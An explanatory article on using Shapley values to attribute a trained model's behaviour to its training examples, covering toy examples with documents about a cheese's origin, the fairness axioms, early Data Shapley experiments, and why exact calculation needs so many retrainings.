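# Shapley values for attributing model behaviour to training examples: cost, redundancy and fractional credit

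## What does it mean to attribute a behaviour to training examples?

Training data attribution is the study of how a model's behaviour depends on the examples it learned from. A machine-learning model starts out as a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A learning algorithm produces the trained model by adjusting the parameters until the program does well on a collection of examples, called the training set. A language model's examples are documents, and its task is to predict the next piece of text. A medical classifier's examples might be patient records with a diagnosis attached. A behaviour is anything the trained model does that someone can observe and score, such as its answer to one question or its error rate on a thousand test cases.

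The Shapley value is one rule for dividing the credit for a behaviour among the training examples. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together should split it. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed using it for training data under the name Data Shapley.

Suppose a language model is asked where the cheese caciocavallo comes from and answers Canada instead of Italy. Which training documents are responsible? The answer is known in this case because *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, planted the error by changing Italy to Canada in the training data. It had various methods rank the training examples by responsibility for the false answer. It then deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each corrupted entity, retrained the model, and counted how often the model still gave the false answers.

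Outside such experiments, nobody has a list of the planted errors. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) looked for the origin of "vegetative electron microscopy", a term for a technique that does not exist. It seems to have originated when scanning two papers from the 1950s joined words from neighbouring columns. The term reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently through a translation error, as the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The researchers gave several language models snippets of the original papers. GPT-3 consistently completed them with the nonsense term, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. Based on what they knew of each model's training data, the researchers named CommonCrawl, an enormous scrape of the web, as the most likely source.

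That comparison is useful, but it doesn't identify a particular document. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because GPT-3 is far larger than GPT-2. Searching CommonCrawl for the phrase would produce a list of pages that contain it, but wouldn't show how much each one mattered to what the model learned. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which concerns how the training data shaped the behaviour. The results can differ greatly. The paper cites work on tracing facts in which the influential examples supported a model's answer without stating the fact.

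Contributive attribution also assumes that the behaviour came from training. In 2024 a Swedish team invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and planted it in two blog posts and two preprints; that April several chatbots were describing it as real. The chatbots may have learned about the disease in training or looked it up on the web while answering, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* does not establish which. If they looked it up, dividing credit among training examples would not explain what they wrote.

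### From a behaviour to a number

Contributive attribution compares a trained model with a hypothetical one that nobody has trained. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) frames the question as how some measure of interest would have changed if the same model had learned from a different dataset. "The same model" here means the same design and learning algorithm, though the parameters will differ. For example, we might want to know whether a model that had never seen the altered cheese examples would still have answered Canada.

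Attributing a behaviour to training examples means answering a counterfactual question, in a limited sense of the word. *GUDA* (2026), a method for image generators, uses "counterfactual" only to mean comparing models trained with and without some group of data. The term does not imply a full causal theory of how a particular model came to produce a particular output.

A coalition S is a subset of the training data, treated as the entire training set of a hypothetical model. Its utility, written v(S), is that model's score on the behaviour of interest.

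For the cheese question, the obvious utility is the probability the model gives the answer "Canada". Anthropic says its own research on influential training examples most often starts from such a measure. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on S would generate the same text or image as the deployed model. Wang, Deng and colleagues take the average over training runs, because training involves chance and two runs on identical data can give different models.

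Other researchers start from the loss on a single query, which is the penalty for a bad prediction. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) negates the loss so that higher utility means better performance. For language models this is usually the previous utility in another form, since the standard loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability. The sign of a document's credit depends on which answer v scores. A document with a large positive credit when v measures the probability of "Canada" helped to cause the mistake, and its credit would normally be negative if v measured the probability of "Italy" instead.

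Ghorbani and Zou mostly attribute something broader, the model's performance on a whole test set. They show that when this performance is a sum of scores on separate test questions, an example's total credit is the sum of its credits for each question. This total can hide an example's effect on a single behaviour. A page with a false claim about one cheese might be wholly responsible for one wrong answer and still make almost no difference to accuracy over a thousand questions.

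Some behaviours, such as rudeness or a tendency to give harmful advice, have no reference answer to score against. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, describes another way to score them. The model generates several answers to a prompt that tends to bring out the behaviour, and a second language model grades how strongly each answer shows it. These grades are used in place of a loss, so any attribution based on them depends on what the second model counts as rude or harmful.

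Ghorbani and Zou stress that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance score and the rest of the training data. A patient's record that is valuable for training a logistic regression may be less valuable for training a neural network, and a record that helps predict whether someone will develop heart disease may do little to help predict when. The credit assigned to an example therefore has no definite meaning unless all three are specified.

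### Adding and removing one player

A player is the unit that receives credit, which may be one example, one document, or all the data from one source. Ghorbani and Zou treated each patient as a player in one experiment and each of 22 British health centres as a player in another. Wang and colleagues treated each of four painters, with all their paintings, as one player. The choice of player affects how credit is divided. If a website carries the same article twice, the two copies split credit when each document is a player, but not when the whole website is one player.

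The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not contain it is the change in utility when i joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Suppose a training set has three documents. Document A states that caciocavallo comes from Canada, document B states that it comes from Italy, and document C describes how to make it and mentions no country. The utility is the probability that the model answers "Canada".

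| Coalition | Probability of "Canada" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| A | 0.90 |
| B | 0.01 |
| C | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0.90 |
| B and C | 0.01 |
| A, B and C | 0.50 |

Adding A alone raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.90, a marginal contribution of 0.85. Adding it to B and C raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.50, a contribution of 0.49. A's contribution therefore depends on what else is in the training set. B has a negative contribution whenever A is present, and C contributes nothing to any coalition.

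The row marked "none" can describe a model that has already learned something. Wang and colleagues use the empty coalition to represent a baseline model trained only on public-domain material. In their language experiment, they first trained a model on general web text, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on different combinations of five other sources. Only those five sources were players, so whatever the model had already learned from the web text was part of the baseline, and no source received credit for it.

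The simplest way to give each player a single number is to take its marginal contribution to all the other data together. This is the leave-one-out effect. With N for the full set of players, it is

v(N) − v(N \ {i})

or, in words, what the utility loses when one removes player i and trains again. In the table, A has a leave-one-out effect of 0.49, B of −0.40 and C of 0. The idea has a long history in statistics, and it is still the practical target of much attribution software. Quirke and colleagues describe the methods in their library as approximations of leave-one-out effects, joined to an assumption that removing a set of examples has roughly the effect of its members' leave-one-out effects added up.

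Suppose two identical documents make the false claim, and either one alone would teach it to the model as well as both would. Removing one doesn't change the utility because the other remains, so each document has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though removing both would make the claim disappear.

*Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) uses duplicates like these to argue for measuring the importance of groups. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove the general version for an idealised model in which the data fall into groups of interchangeable points and one point from a group is as good as all of them. If every group has at least two members, the leave-one-out effect is exactly zero for every point in the dataset. Real duplicates rarely have an effect of exactly zero, since a second copy can strengthen what a model learned from the first.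 But the effect can mislead without being exactly zero, and the additive assumption in Quirke and colleagues' account fails here because the two documents' separate effects sum to zero, while removing both has a large effect.

Leave-one-out measures only what an example adds to the rest of the training set, so it misses what the example adds to smaller subsets, or coalitions. When two examples are copies of each other, each makes a large marginal contribution to any coalition that lacks the other. The Shapley value includes these contributions by averaging an example's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the examples could be added.

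### Training examples and input features

Readers who have met Shapley values in machine learning probably know them from feature attribution, which studies how the parts of an input affected the output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from data attribution in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. The popular tool SHAP uses Shapley values for feature attribution, and its players are things like the pixels of an image or the words of a question.

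In the cheese example, feature attribution would measure how much the words "caciocavallo" and "country" in the question each pushed the model towards "Canada". It hides some of the words and records how the answer changes, while the model's parameters stay fixed. Data attribution keeps the question fixed and varies the training set, so each coalition of examples in principle requires training a new model. Both methods use the same formula, but a SHAP score can show that the answer depended on the word "caciocavallo" without identifying the training examples that led the model to call the cheese Canadian.

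Zhang and colleagues add component attribution, which assigns credit to internal parts of a model, such as single neurons. Researchers have used Shapley values for this too.

### What the credit is for

Quirke and colleagues write that computing the Shapley value of every data point could, in principle, solve the problem of data attribution exactly. Whether it does depends on the purpose of the attribution, and there are at least three: explaining a behaviour, deciding which data to remove or keep, and dividing payment. The two identical documents show that these purposes can require different answers. Someone explaining the false claim should report that either document was enough to produce it, but someone who wants the claim gone has to delete both. If the documents had been valuable rather than false, their owners might reasonably split one fee.

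OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. The habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that users could select, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI found that a reward signal used to train this personality tended to favour outputs with creature words, and that such outputs had probably entered later training data, where a search turned up many examples. The main cause was therefore the reward signal rather than any training example. Data attribution in the sense used so far holds the learning algorithm fixed, including the reward, and divides credit among the data alone. It could have flagged the training examples that mentioned goblins, but it could not have assigned any credit to the reward.

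OpenAI then removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, which is an example of the second use. For this use, a score is good if it correctly predicts how the model changes when someone changes the data. Ghorbani and Zou propose discarding examples with low values and collecting more like those with high values. In one experiment, they had a pool of 2,000 further patients, each of whom would cost something to recruit, and used the values of the existing patients to guess whom to add first.

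Using scores to decide how to change the training data requires more of them than using them to explain a behaviour. Matlin and colleagues argue that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the data mixture are different interventions, and that an estimate for one does not support conclusions about another. They also warn against treating past contribution as future value, since a document that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it. Bai and Zhi criticise the common practice of keeping the examples with the highest scores. A near-duplicate of an example already chosen adds almost nothing, however high its own score, and a fixed list of scores does not account for this.

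Wang and colleagues designed their scheme for paying copyright owners. The owners are the players, and each one's share of the revenue from a generated work is proportional to its Shapley value, with negative values set to zero. Retraining experiments test predictions, so they cannot show that such a split is fair. Fairness depends on principles that the parties would have to accept and on facts outside the model. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) cautions in its ethics statement that attribution scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to compensation. Unlike the other uses, payment also requires the shares to add up to the total paid to the owners.

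## How does the Shapley value divide credit among training examples?

Training examples can be added to an empty collection one at a time, in many different orders. In each order, an example receives credit for the change in utility when it joins, which is its marginal contribution to the examples already there. Its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders.

Each collection of training examples formed along the way is a coalition, and these orders only determine how much each coalition counts in the average. They are unrelated to the order in which a learning algorithm reads its data.

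### Two forms of the formula

With n players there are n! possible orders, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Let P be the set of players who come before player i in a given order. The Shapley value of i, written φᵢ, is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Many orders put the same players before i, and i makes the same marginal contribution in all of them. Grouping those orders together gives a second form, which runs over coalitions instead:

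φᵢ = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / [n × C(n − 1, s)]

Here s is the number of players in S, and C(n − 1, s) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose s players from the n − 1 players other than i. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives both forms.

The two forms agree because the weight on S in the second form is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The s members of S can be arranged in s! orders and the n − 1 − s players after i in (n − 1 − s)! orders, so this happens in s! × (n − 1 − s)! of the n! orders. Since C(n − 1, s) equals (n − 1)! / [s! × (n − 1 − s)!], the fraction is 1 / [n × C(n − 1, s)].

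This weighting is equivalent to averaging i's contribution over all coalitions of each size, from 0 to n − 1, and then averaging those n results. In a training set of 1,000 examples, the average for coalitions of 10 examples counts as much as the average for coalitions of 990. The leave-one-out effect is the result for the largest size, 999, so it has one thousandth of the weight.

In the cheese table from the previous section, document A, which names Canada, gets 0.67. Document B, which names Italy, gets −0.22, and document C, which names no country, gets 0.

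### A game with three documents

In a variant of this example, document A still states outright that caciocavallo comes from Canada, but document B says that the cheese comes from a certain village, and document C says that this village is in Canada. The utility is 1 if the trained model answers "Canada" and 0 if it doesn't. We assume that the model can combine B and C, and that neither helps without the other. A coalition then has a utility of 1 if it contains A, or both B and C, and 0 otherwise.

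| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A gets the credit unless it is added last, because by then the model has already learned the answer from B and C. B gets the credit only when C has been added and A has not, which happens in one of the six orders. C likewise gets it in one order, when B has been added and A has not.

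The coalition form gives the same numbers. A adds 1 to the empty coalition (weight 1/3), to B alone (1/6) and to C alone (1/6), but nothing to B and C together (1/3). Its total is 2/3. B adds 1 only to C alone (1/6), so its total is 1/6.

All three leave-one-out effects are 0. Without A, the model still gets the answer from B and C, and without B or C it still has A. Someone who looked only at these effects might conclude that none of the documents mattered, although the model had no other source for the claim.

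A's value of 2/3 is the share of orderings in which adding A changes the answer. A model trained on A alone already has the full utility of 1, so the fraction doesn't mean that A is insufficient by itself.

### What the four requirements mean for training data

Game theorists usually justify the Shapley value by proving that it is the only rule that meets a set of requirements, or axioms, for fair division. The four standard axioms are efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity.

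Efficiency requires the credits to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the utility of the full data minus that of no data. The Shapley value satisfies this because adding the examples one at a time, in any order, takes the utility from v(∅) to v(N), so the changes add up to the difference. Averaging over orders doesn't change the total. In the cheese table, 0.67 − 0.22 + 0 = 0.45, which is the final probability of 0.50 minus the initial 0.05. Jia and colleagues call this requirement group rationality and simplify it by assuming that the empty coalition has zero utility.

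Efficiency also limits the total credit available. In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou trained a classifier on data from 1,000 patients. It predicted breast cancer correctly for 68.7% of test patients, compared with about 50% for guessing. The total credit to divide among the training patients was therefore less than 19 percentage points, an average of under 0.02 points each.

Symmetry requires equal credit for two examples that make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither. Exact copies always meet this condition, but examples with different content can too. B and C in the three-document game contain different facts and still get 1/6 each, because replacing one with the other never changes a coalition's utility. Jia and colleagues say that the players' names should not affect their value. The cost of collecting an example doesn't affect its credit either, unless the utility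 includes that cost.

The null player requirement gives zero to an example that adds nothing to any coalition, like the cheese document that names no country. This condition is stricter than having a leave-one-out effect of zero. All three documents in the game have a leave-one-out effect of zero, but none is a null player. A Shapley value of zero also doesn't prove that an example made no difference, because its contributions can cancel out if it helps small coalitions and harms large ones.

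Additivity requires that if the utility v is the sum of two scores, each example's credit under v is the sum of its credits under the two scores. An example's credit for a whole test set is therefore the sum of its credits for the individual questions. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) states a broader version called linearity, which also covers multiplying a score by a constant.

Additivity also applies within an answer. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If the utility is the log-probability, a document's credit for the sentence is therefore the sum of its credits for the words. Additivity doesn't help in this way with a utility like "the model gets every question right", which isn't a sum of scores on the separate questions. It also doesn't give a way to convert credit for a log-probability into credit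 for the probability itself.

### Which requirements single out the Shapley value?

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in the early 1950s. Jia and colleagues (2019) cite earlier work that used it to price personal data, but only in simple models of networks and recommendation systems where a formula gives the value directly. Their paper and another 2019 paper by Ghorbani and Zou applied it to machine learning models, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits both as pioneers. Its uses now include finding wrong labels, selecting and debugging data, and running data markets, according to *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026).

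The two papers had different purposes. Jia and colleagues were building a data market with one of the largest hospitals in the United States, where patients would submit parts of their medical records and analysts would pay to train models on them. They needed a way to divide the payment among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou thought Shapley values were more useful for understanding the data than for setting payments, and they explicitly did not propose paying people exactly their Shapley values.

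Jia and colleagues state the standard theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four requirements. In their preprint, Ghorbani and Zou leave out efficiency and claim that null player, symmetry and additivity alone fix the formula up to a constant factor C. The leave-one-out effect is a counterexample to this claim.

Leave-one-out effects share three properties with Shapley values. An example that adds nothing to any coalition adds nothing to the full data, so its leave-one-out effect is zero. Removing either of two interchangeable examples leaves the same utility, so their effects are equal. The effect for a sum of two scores is the sum of the effects for each score. Yet in the cheese table the leave-one-out effects are 0.49, −0.40 and 0, while the Shapley values are 0.67, −0.22 and 0, and the two sets aren't proportional. Ghorbani and Zou criticise leave-one-out for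 lacking the properties of a fair valuation, but the one it lacks is efficiency, which isn't on their list.

The proof of the standard theorem shows what goes wrong. Apart from its starting value v(∅), any utility is a sum of building blocks, each multiplied by a positive or negative number. Each block belongs to one group of players and is worth 1 when the whole group is present and 0 otherwise. The three-document game is a block for A, plus a block for B and C, minus a block for all three. The last block is subtracted because the first two count the same answer twice when all three documents are present.

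Within a block, the null player requirement gives nothing to players outside the group, symmetry gives each member the same amount, and efficiency makes that amount 1 divided by the size of the group. Additivity then combines the blocks, so A gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, while B and C each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. These match the values from the six orders.

Without efficiency, nothing determines how much each member of a block receives. Leave-one-out gives every member 1, because removing any one of them makes the block worthless, and all three documents end up with 1 − 1 = 0. The amount can differ for each block size, so the three properties leave n numbers undetermined, whereas Ghorbani and Zou allow for only one.

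Game theorists had studied the role of efficiency in the Shapley value long before 2019. Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989) includes efficiency among the axioms that characterise the rule. An earlier paper by Neyman, Dubey and Weber, *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, identified the rules that remain when efficiency is dropped. These are the semivalues, which average marginal contributions with weights that depend only on coalition size. Leave-one-out is a semivalue.

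Ghorbani and Zou did not correct the claim in the version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019. They still write in the abstract that Data Shapley "uniquely satisfies several natural properties". A detailed blog summary of the published paper, also titled *Data Shapley* (2019), lists the same three properties and the same arbitrary constant. Two follow-up papers, *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) and *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020), repeat the three-property theorem. *WeightedSHAP* (2022), a paper on feature attribution, correctly lists four axioms and uses the name semivalue for a rule that satisfies the three other than efficiency.

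The confusion may come from how Shapley counted his axioms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, he had three, including an efficiency axiom that also covered the null player requirement. This axiom applies to any coalition T that contains all the players who make a difference, and it requires the credits in T to add up to the coalition's value, v(T). Adding a player who makes no difference leaves that value unchanged, so the player's credit must be zero.

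The preprint also makes a smaller mistake by giving 1/n!, instead of 1/n, as the constant that makes the coalition form equal the random-order form. With 1/n!, the three documents would get 1/3, 1/12 and 1/12, which add up to only half the utility.

Neither mistake affects the experiments. Ghorbani and Zou estimated their values by sampling random orders, for which they give the correct formula, and a constant multiplier would not have changed the ranking anyway. They do weaken the argument that anyone who accepts three modest properties must accept the Shapley value, because one must also want the credits to add up to the total. A data market needs this property, called efficiency, but someone ranking examples to find wrong labels doesn't. *Beta Shapley* relaxes efficiency on the ground that it is "not critical for machine learning settings".

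The theorem's four requirements determine how credit is divided only once someone has chosen the utility. *The surprising amount of arbitrariness in Shapley-value data valuation* warns that the results depend on many decisions by the practitioner, often about matters outside the learning task, and that this threatens the fairness the axioms are supposed to secure. Ghorbani and Zou's results show how much the choice of learning algorithm can matter. They used three algorithms to value the data from 22 British health centres for predicting ten kinds of cancer, and compared the resulting rankings of the centres by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Although each algorithm's values can meet every axiom, the correlation between logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier averaged only 0.32 over the ten cancers, and for one cancer it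 was −0.17.

### The first experiments

Ghorbani and Zou's 2019 experiments used small models and, in most cases, no more than a few thousand examples. They compared Data Shapley mainly with leave-one-out and with choosing examples at random.

In one group of tests, Ghorbani and Zou deliberately gave some training examples the wrong label, so that the model was trained on wrong answers for them. They flipped the labels of 600 of 3,000 emails in a spam-filtering task, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 of 1,000 images of clothing. They used a naive Bayes classifier (a simple method based on word counts) for the emails, logistic regression for the flowers and a small neural network for the clothes. The utility was accuracy on separate test data. They then went through the training examples from the lowest Shapley value to the highest, correcting any wrong label they came to.

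Data Shapley found the wrong labels earliest in all three tasks. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flowers, but on the emails and clothes it was about as good as inspecting examples at random. For both flowers and clothes, the five images with the lowest Shapley values were all mislabelled. This is good evidence that a low value can indicate a bad example, because the researchers knew which labels they had changed.

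In another test, Ghorbani and Zou added random noise to 100 of 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish without changing the labels. They repeated this with ten different sets of noisy images at each noise level. The more noise they added, the lower the average Shapley value of the noisy images.

Nobody knows in advance which medical records are bad training examples, so the researchers tested the Shapley values by removing data. They used UK Biobank, a large British collection of health records, and trained a logistic regression on 1,000 patients to predict cancer. They removed patients in order of value, retraining as they went, and measured accuracy on patients not used to compute the values. Removing the most valuable patients first lowered accuracy faster than removing patients at random. The leave-one-out ranking was only slightly better than a random one. Removing the least valuable patients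 first raised accuracy, so some patients' records had been harming the model.

The values also helped identify which patients to recruit. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second model to predict a patient's value from the patient's characteristics and applied it to the 2,000 candidates mentioned earlier. Adding patients with high predicted values improved the cancer model more than adding random ones, while adding patients with low predicted values could make it worse. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* later found that choosing data by Shapley value gave inconsistent results, sometimes no better than random selection.

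Ghorbani and Zou also used Shapley values to adapt training data to a different source of test data. They dropped the training examples with negative values and weighted the rest by their values. Adapting a spam filter from emails to text messages this way raised its accuracy from 68.4% to 86.4%. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 37.8% for classifying skin lesions and from 84.1% to 91.5% for classifying people's gender from photographs. Part of the gain may come from extra information, since calculating the values requires labelled examples from the new source, which training on the original data alone does not use.

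A high value in these experiments means that an example is useful for a particular test set, which is narrower than quality in the everyday sense. In an experiment on hospital readmissions, Ghorbani and Zou divided patients into 146 groups by age, gender and race. Older patients got higher values than younger ones, and racial minorities got lower values. The low values don't show that the minority patients' records were inaccurate. If the test set contained few similar patients, even accurate records could have done little to improve the score.

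The experiments also provide little evidence about how well Shapley values explain a single behaviour. The researchers knew which emails had the wrong label, but not which emails had led the model to misclassify a particular message. Additivity means that credit for that one message is well defined, but none of the tests checks that credit. Random label flips also tend to produce scattered, largely unrelated mistakes, whereas a false claim on many web pages involves redundancy, because each page can make the others unnecessary, as A does with B and C.

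The tests that removed patients or inspected labels used only the ranking of the scores. If the three documents had received 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 instead of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the order of removal would have been the same. The results therefore support Data Shapley's ranking of examples, but they don't test whether A's share should be two thirds.

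## Why does the calculation need so many retrainings?

Ghorbani and Zou estimated the Shapley values in these experiments because an exact calculation needs the utility of every coalition, and each utility requires a trained model. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the total computing time as the number of utilities multiplied by the average time to compute one. Computing a utility takes milliseconds in traditional game theory, but it can take hours or even months when it involves training a model.

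### Two costs that multiply

With n players there are 2ⁿ coalitions, since each player is either in or out. Ten players can form 1,024 coalitions, 30 can form over a billion, and the 1,000 patients in the breast cancer experiment can form about 10³⁰¹.

Retraining a language model for every coalition takes a long time even with only a few players. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* reports that training GPT-2-small, the smallest version of a 2019 language model, took about four days on one A100, a graphics processor (GPU) built for data centres. The training text came from 16 domains of the Pile, a large public collection with sources such as Wikipedia. If each domain is a player, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 coalitions. At four days each, training on all of them would take about 262,000 GPU-days, or roughly 718 years on a single A100.

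That figure assumes that training on any coalition takes as long as training on the full data. If training time were proportional to the amount of text, the total would fall by half, because each domain belongs to half of the coalitions. Computing leave-one-out effects for the same 16 domains takes only 17 training runs (68 GPU-days), one on all the data and one without each domain.

The number of models also grows exponentially in *ShapleyLaw* (2026), a paper on choosing the mix of languages for training a model. Exact Shapley values for K languages need 2ᴷ − 1 trained models, one for each coalition except the empty one, which needs no training. For ten languages, that is 1,023 models. *ShapleyLaw* instead approximates the values from a single training run.

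### Is there an exact shortcut?

If the only way to learn a coalition's utility is to train a model on it, we must train on every coalition to be sure of the exact Shapley values. In the three-document game, A names Canada outright, and B and C together imply it. Suppose we have trained a model on every coalition except the one containing just B and C. If that last model would answer "Canada", A's Shapley value is 2/3. If it wouldn't, A's value is 1. The seven utilities we already have are the same in both cases, so we can't determine A's value from them.

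This reasoning applies to any missing coalition, because the formula gives each one some weight. *Local Shapley* (2026) uses a similar argument to prove that an exact algorithm must evaluate every distinct coalition its calculation depends on, even if it can use earlier results to choose each coalition.

The calculation can also be hard even when each utility is quick to compute. Jia and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Deng and Papadimitriou to say that computing the Shapley value, in its most general form, can be #P-complete. The class #P consists of counting problems, such as counting the ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and the #P-complete problems are the hardest in it. Nobody knows how to solve them in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that it can be done.

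*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) attributes this hardness to the need to evaluate all coalitions, but these are two different obstacles. In a parliament where each party has a fixed number of seats, adding up a coalition's seats shows whether it has a majority. Calculating the parties' Shapley values can still be hard, because it involves counting, for each party, the coalitions that would gain a majority if it joined.

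The hardness result concerns exact values in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out approximations, or fast exact methods for games with a convenient structure. If each document added a fixed amount to the utility whatever else was present, that amount would be its Shapley value and no counting would be needed. Fast exact methods also exist for utilities in the form of a decision tree. Nobody has shown that the utility of a neural network's training data has such a structure in general, so most researchers settle for an approximation.

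### Sampling the orders

The standard approximation is permutation sampling. It uses the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders, but draws some orders at random instead of going through all n! of them:

1. Put the training examples in a random order.
2. Measure the utility of the model with no training examples.
3. Train a model on the first example, another on the first two, and so on up to the full data, and measure the utility of each.
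4. Credit each example with the change in utility when it joined.
5. Repeat with new random orders and average each example's credits.

Each order requires n trainings and produces one sample of every example's marginal contribution. The estimates are unbiased, meaning they would be right on average if the whole procedure were repeated many times. They also satisfy efficiency, however few orders are used.

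Individual shares can still be far off. In the three-document game, averaging over only the orders A, B, C and B, C, A gives A and C half the credit each and B nothing, while the true values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. A's contribution is 1 in two thirds of the orders and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is about 0.47. The standard error of the average, its typical distance from the true value, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of orders. It is about 0.047 after 100 orders and 0.0047 after 10,000, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many trainings.

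Jia and colleagues give a number of orders that is always enough:

(2r²n / ε²) × log(2n / δ)

Here n is the number of examples, r is the range of the utility, and log is the natural logarithm. The formula guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all n values is at most ε.

For 1,000 examples and a utility between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 200,000 × 10.6, or about 2.1 million orders. Each order needs 1,000 trainings, so the calculation needs 2.1 billion trainings, which would take 67 years at one second each.

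Even this guarantee is weak for individual examples. It keeps the overall error below 0.1 by keeping each value within about 0.003 of the truth. But the 1,000 examples share a total value of at most 1, so their average is at most 0.001. The guarantee is too loose to distinguish an average example from a worthless one.

The number is so large because the formula covers the worst case, in which an example's contribution might vary between −1 and 1 from one order to the next. Most contributions in a large training set vary much less. If they had a standard deviation of 0.01, ten orders would give each value a standard error of about 0.003 and would take 10,000 trainings instead of 2.1 billion. Ghorbani and Zou kept sampling until the averages stabilised, but they don't report how many orders or trainings that took.

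Jia and colleagues point out that if a model can be updated with a new example without retraining from scratch, one pass through the data replaces the n trainings otherwise needed for each order. Ghorbani and Zou applied this idea to models trained by gradient descent in a variant called Gradient Shapley. It updates the model's parameters on one example at a time, in the sampled order, and credits each example with the resulting change in performance. This measures a different learning process, in which the model is trained on each example only once. In their tests, the correlation between Gradient Shapley values and those from their main method ranged from 0.57 to 0.97.

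### Stopping an order early

Ghorbani and Zou's main method, Truncated Monte Carlo, cuts the number of trainings per order. The first few examples in an order usually change the utility a lot, and later ones add less and less. Once the utility is close enough to that of the full data, the method stops training and gives the remaining examples in that order zero credit.

"Close enough" depends on how precisely the test set can measure performance. Ghorbani and Zou propose resampling the test set many times to see how much the model's score varies, then treating differences smaller than this variation as zero.

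Truncation reduces the number of trainings in the three-document game without changing the values. If A comes first, the model already answers "Canada", so there is no need to train on A with B or C. Across the six possible orders, the method needs an average of 1.67 trainings per order instead of 3.

The method assumes that the remaining examples would have made little difference, which can fail when helpful and harmful examples cancel out. Suppose the probability of "Canada" is already at its full-data level of 0.50 when two documents remain, one naming Canada and the other Italy. The first would raise the probability and the second would lower it again, but truncation gives both zero credit, and sampling more orders doesn't remove this kind of error.

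Ghorbani and Zou found correlations of 0.984 to 0.995 between the estimates and exact values on artificial datasets of 4 to 14 points, where a full calculation needs at most 16,384 coalitions. They also tried stopping every order at a fixed position in artificial datasets of 100 and 1,000 points. Values based on the first quarter of each order had a rank correlation of around 0.8 with values from complete orders. Stopping that early may be good enough to find the worst examples, but it changes many of the ranks.

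### Using each model for every example

In permutation sampling, each trained model provides information about only two examples, the one just added to the training set and the one added next. Other methods train on random coalitions and use each result to estimate the credit of every example.

Jia and colleagues adapted one such method from group testing, a technique for finding defective items by testing many of them together. It draws random coalitions, mostly very small or very large ones, and measures their utility. For any two examples, it compares the coalitions that contain only the first with those that contain only the second. If each coalition size is drawn with the right probability, this comparison estimates the difference between the two examples' Shapley values. The method then looks for values that fit all these differences and add up to the utility of the full data.

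Like the bound for permutation sampling, this method assumes only that the utility stays within a known range. The number of trainings it needs grows in proportion to n(log n)², compared with n² log n for permutation sampling. (Jia and colleagues corrected this figure after publishing an earlier version of the paper.)

The method is less practical than its growth rate suggests. With 1,000 examples and the same ε and δ as before, its guarantee requires about 1.4 billion trainings, compared with 2.1 billion for permutation sampling. The advantage becomes large only for bigger datasets. With 100,000 examples, the method's guarantee requires about 380 billion trainings, compared with about 30 trillion for permutation sampling.

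Jia and colleagues don't say how many models they trained in their experiments. They report that group testing was several orders of magnitude faster than permutation sampling on large training sets. They tested this with logistic regression on 900 photographs of dogs and fish, and made the larger training sets by adding copies of these photographs.

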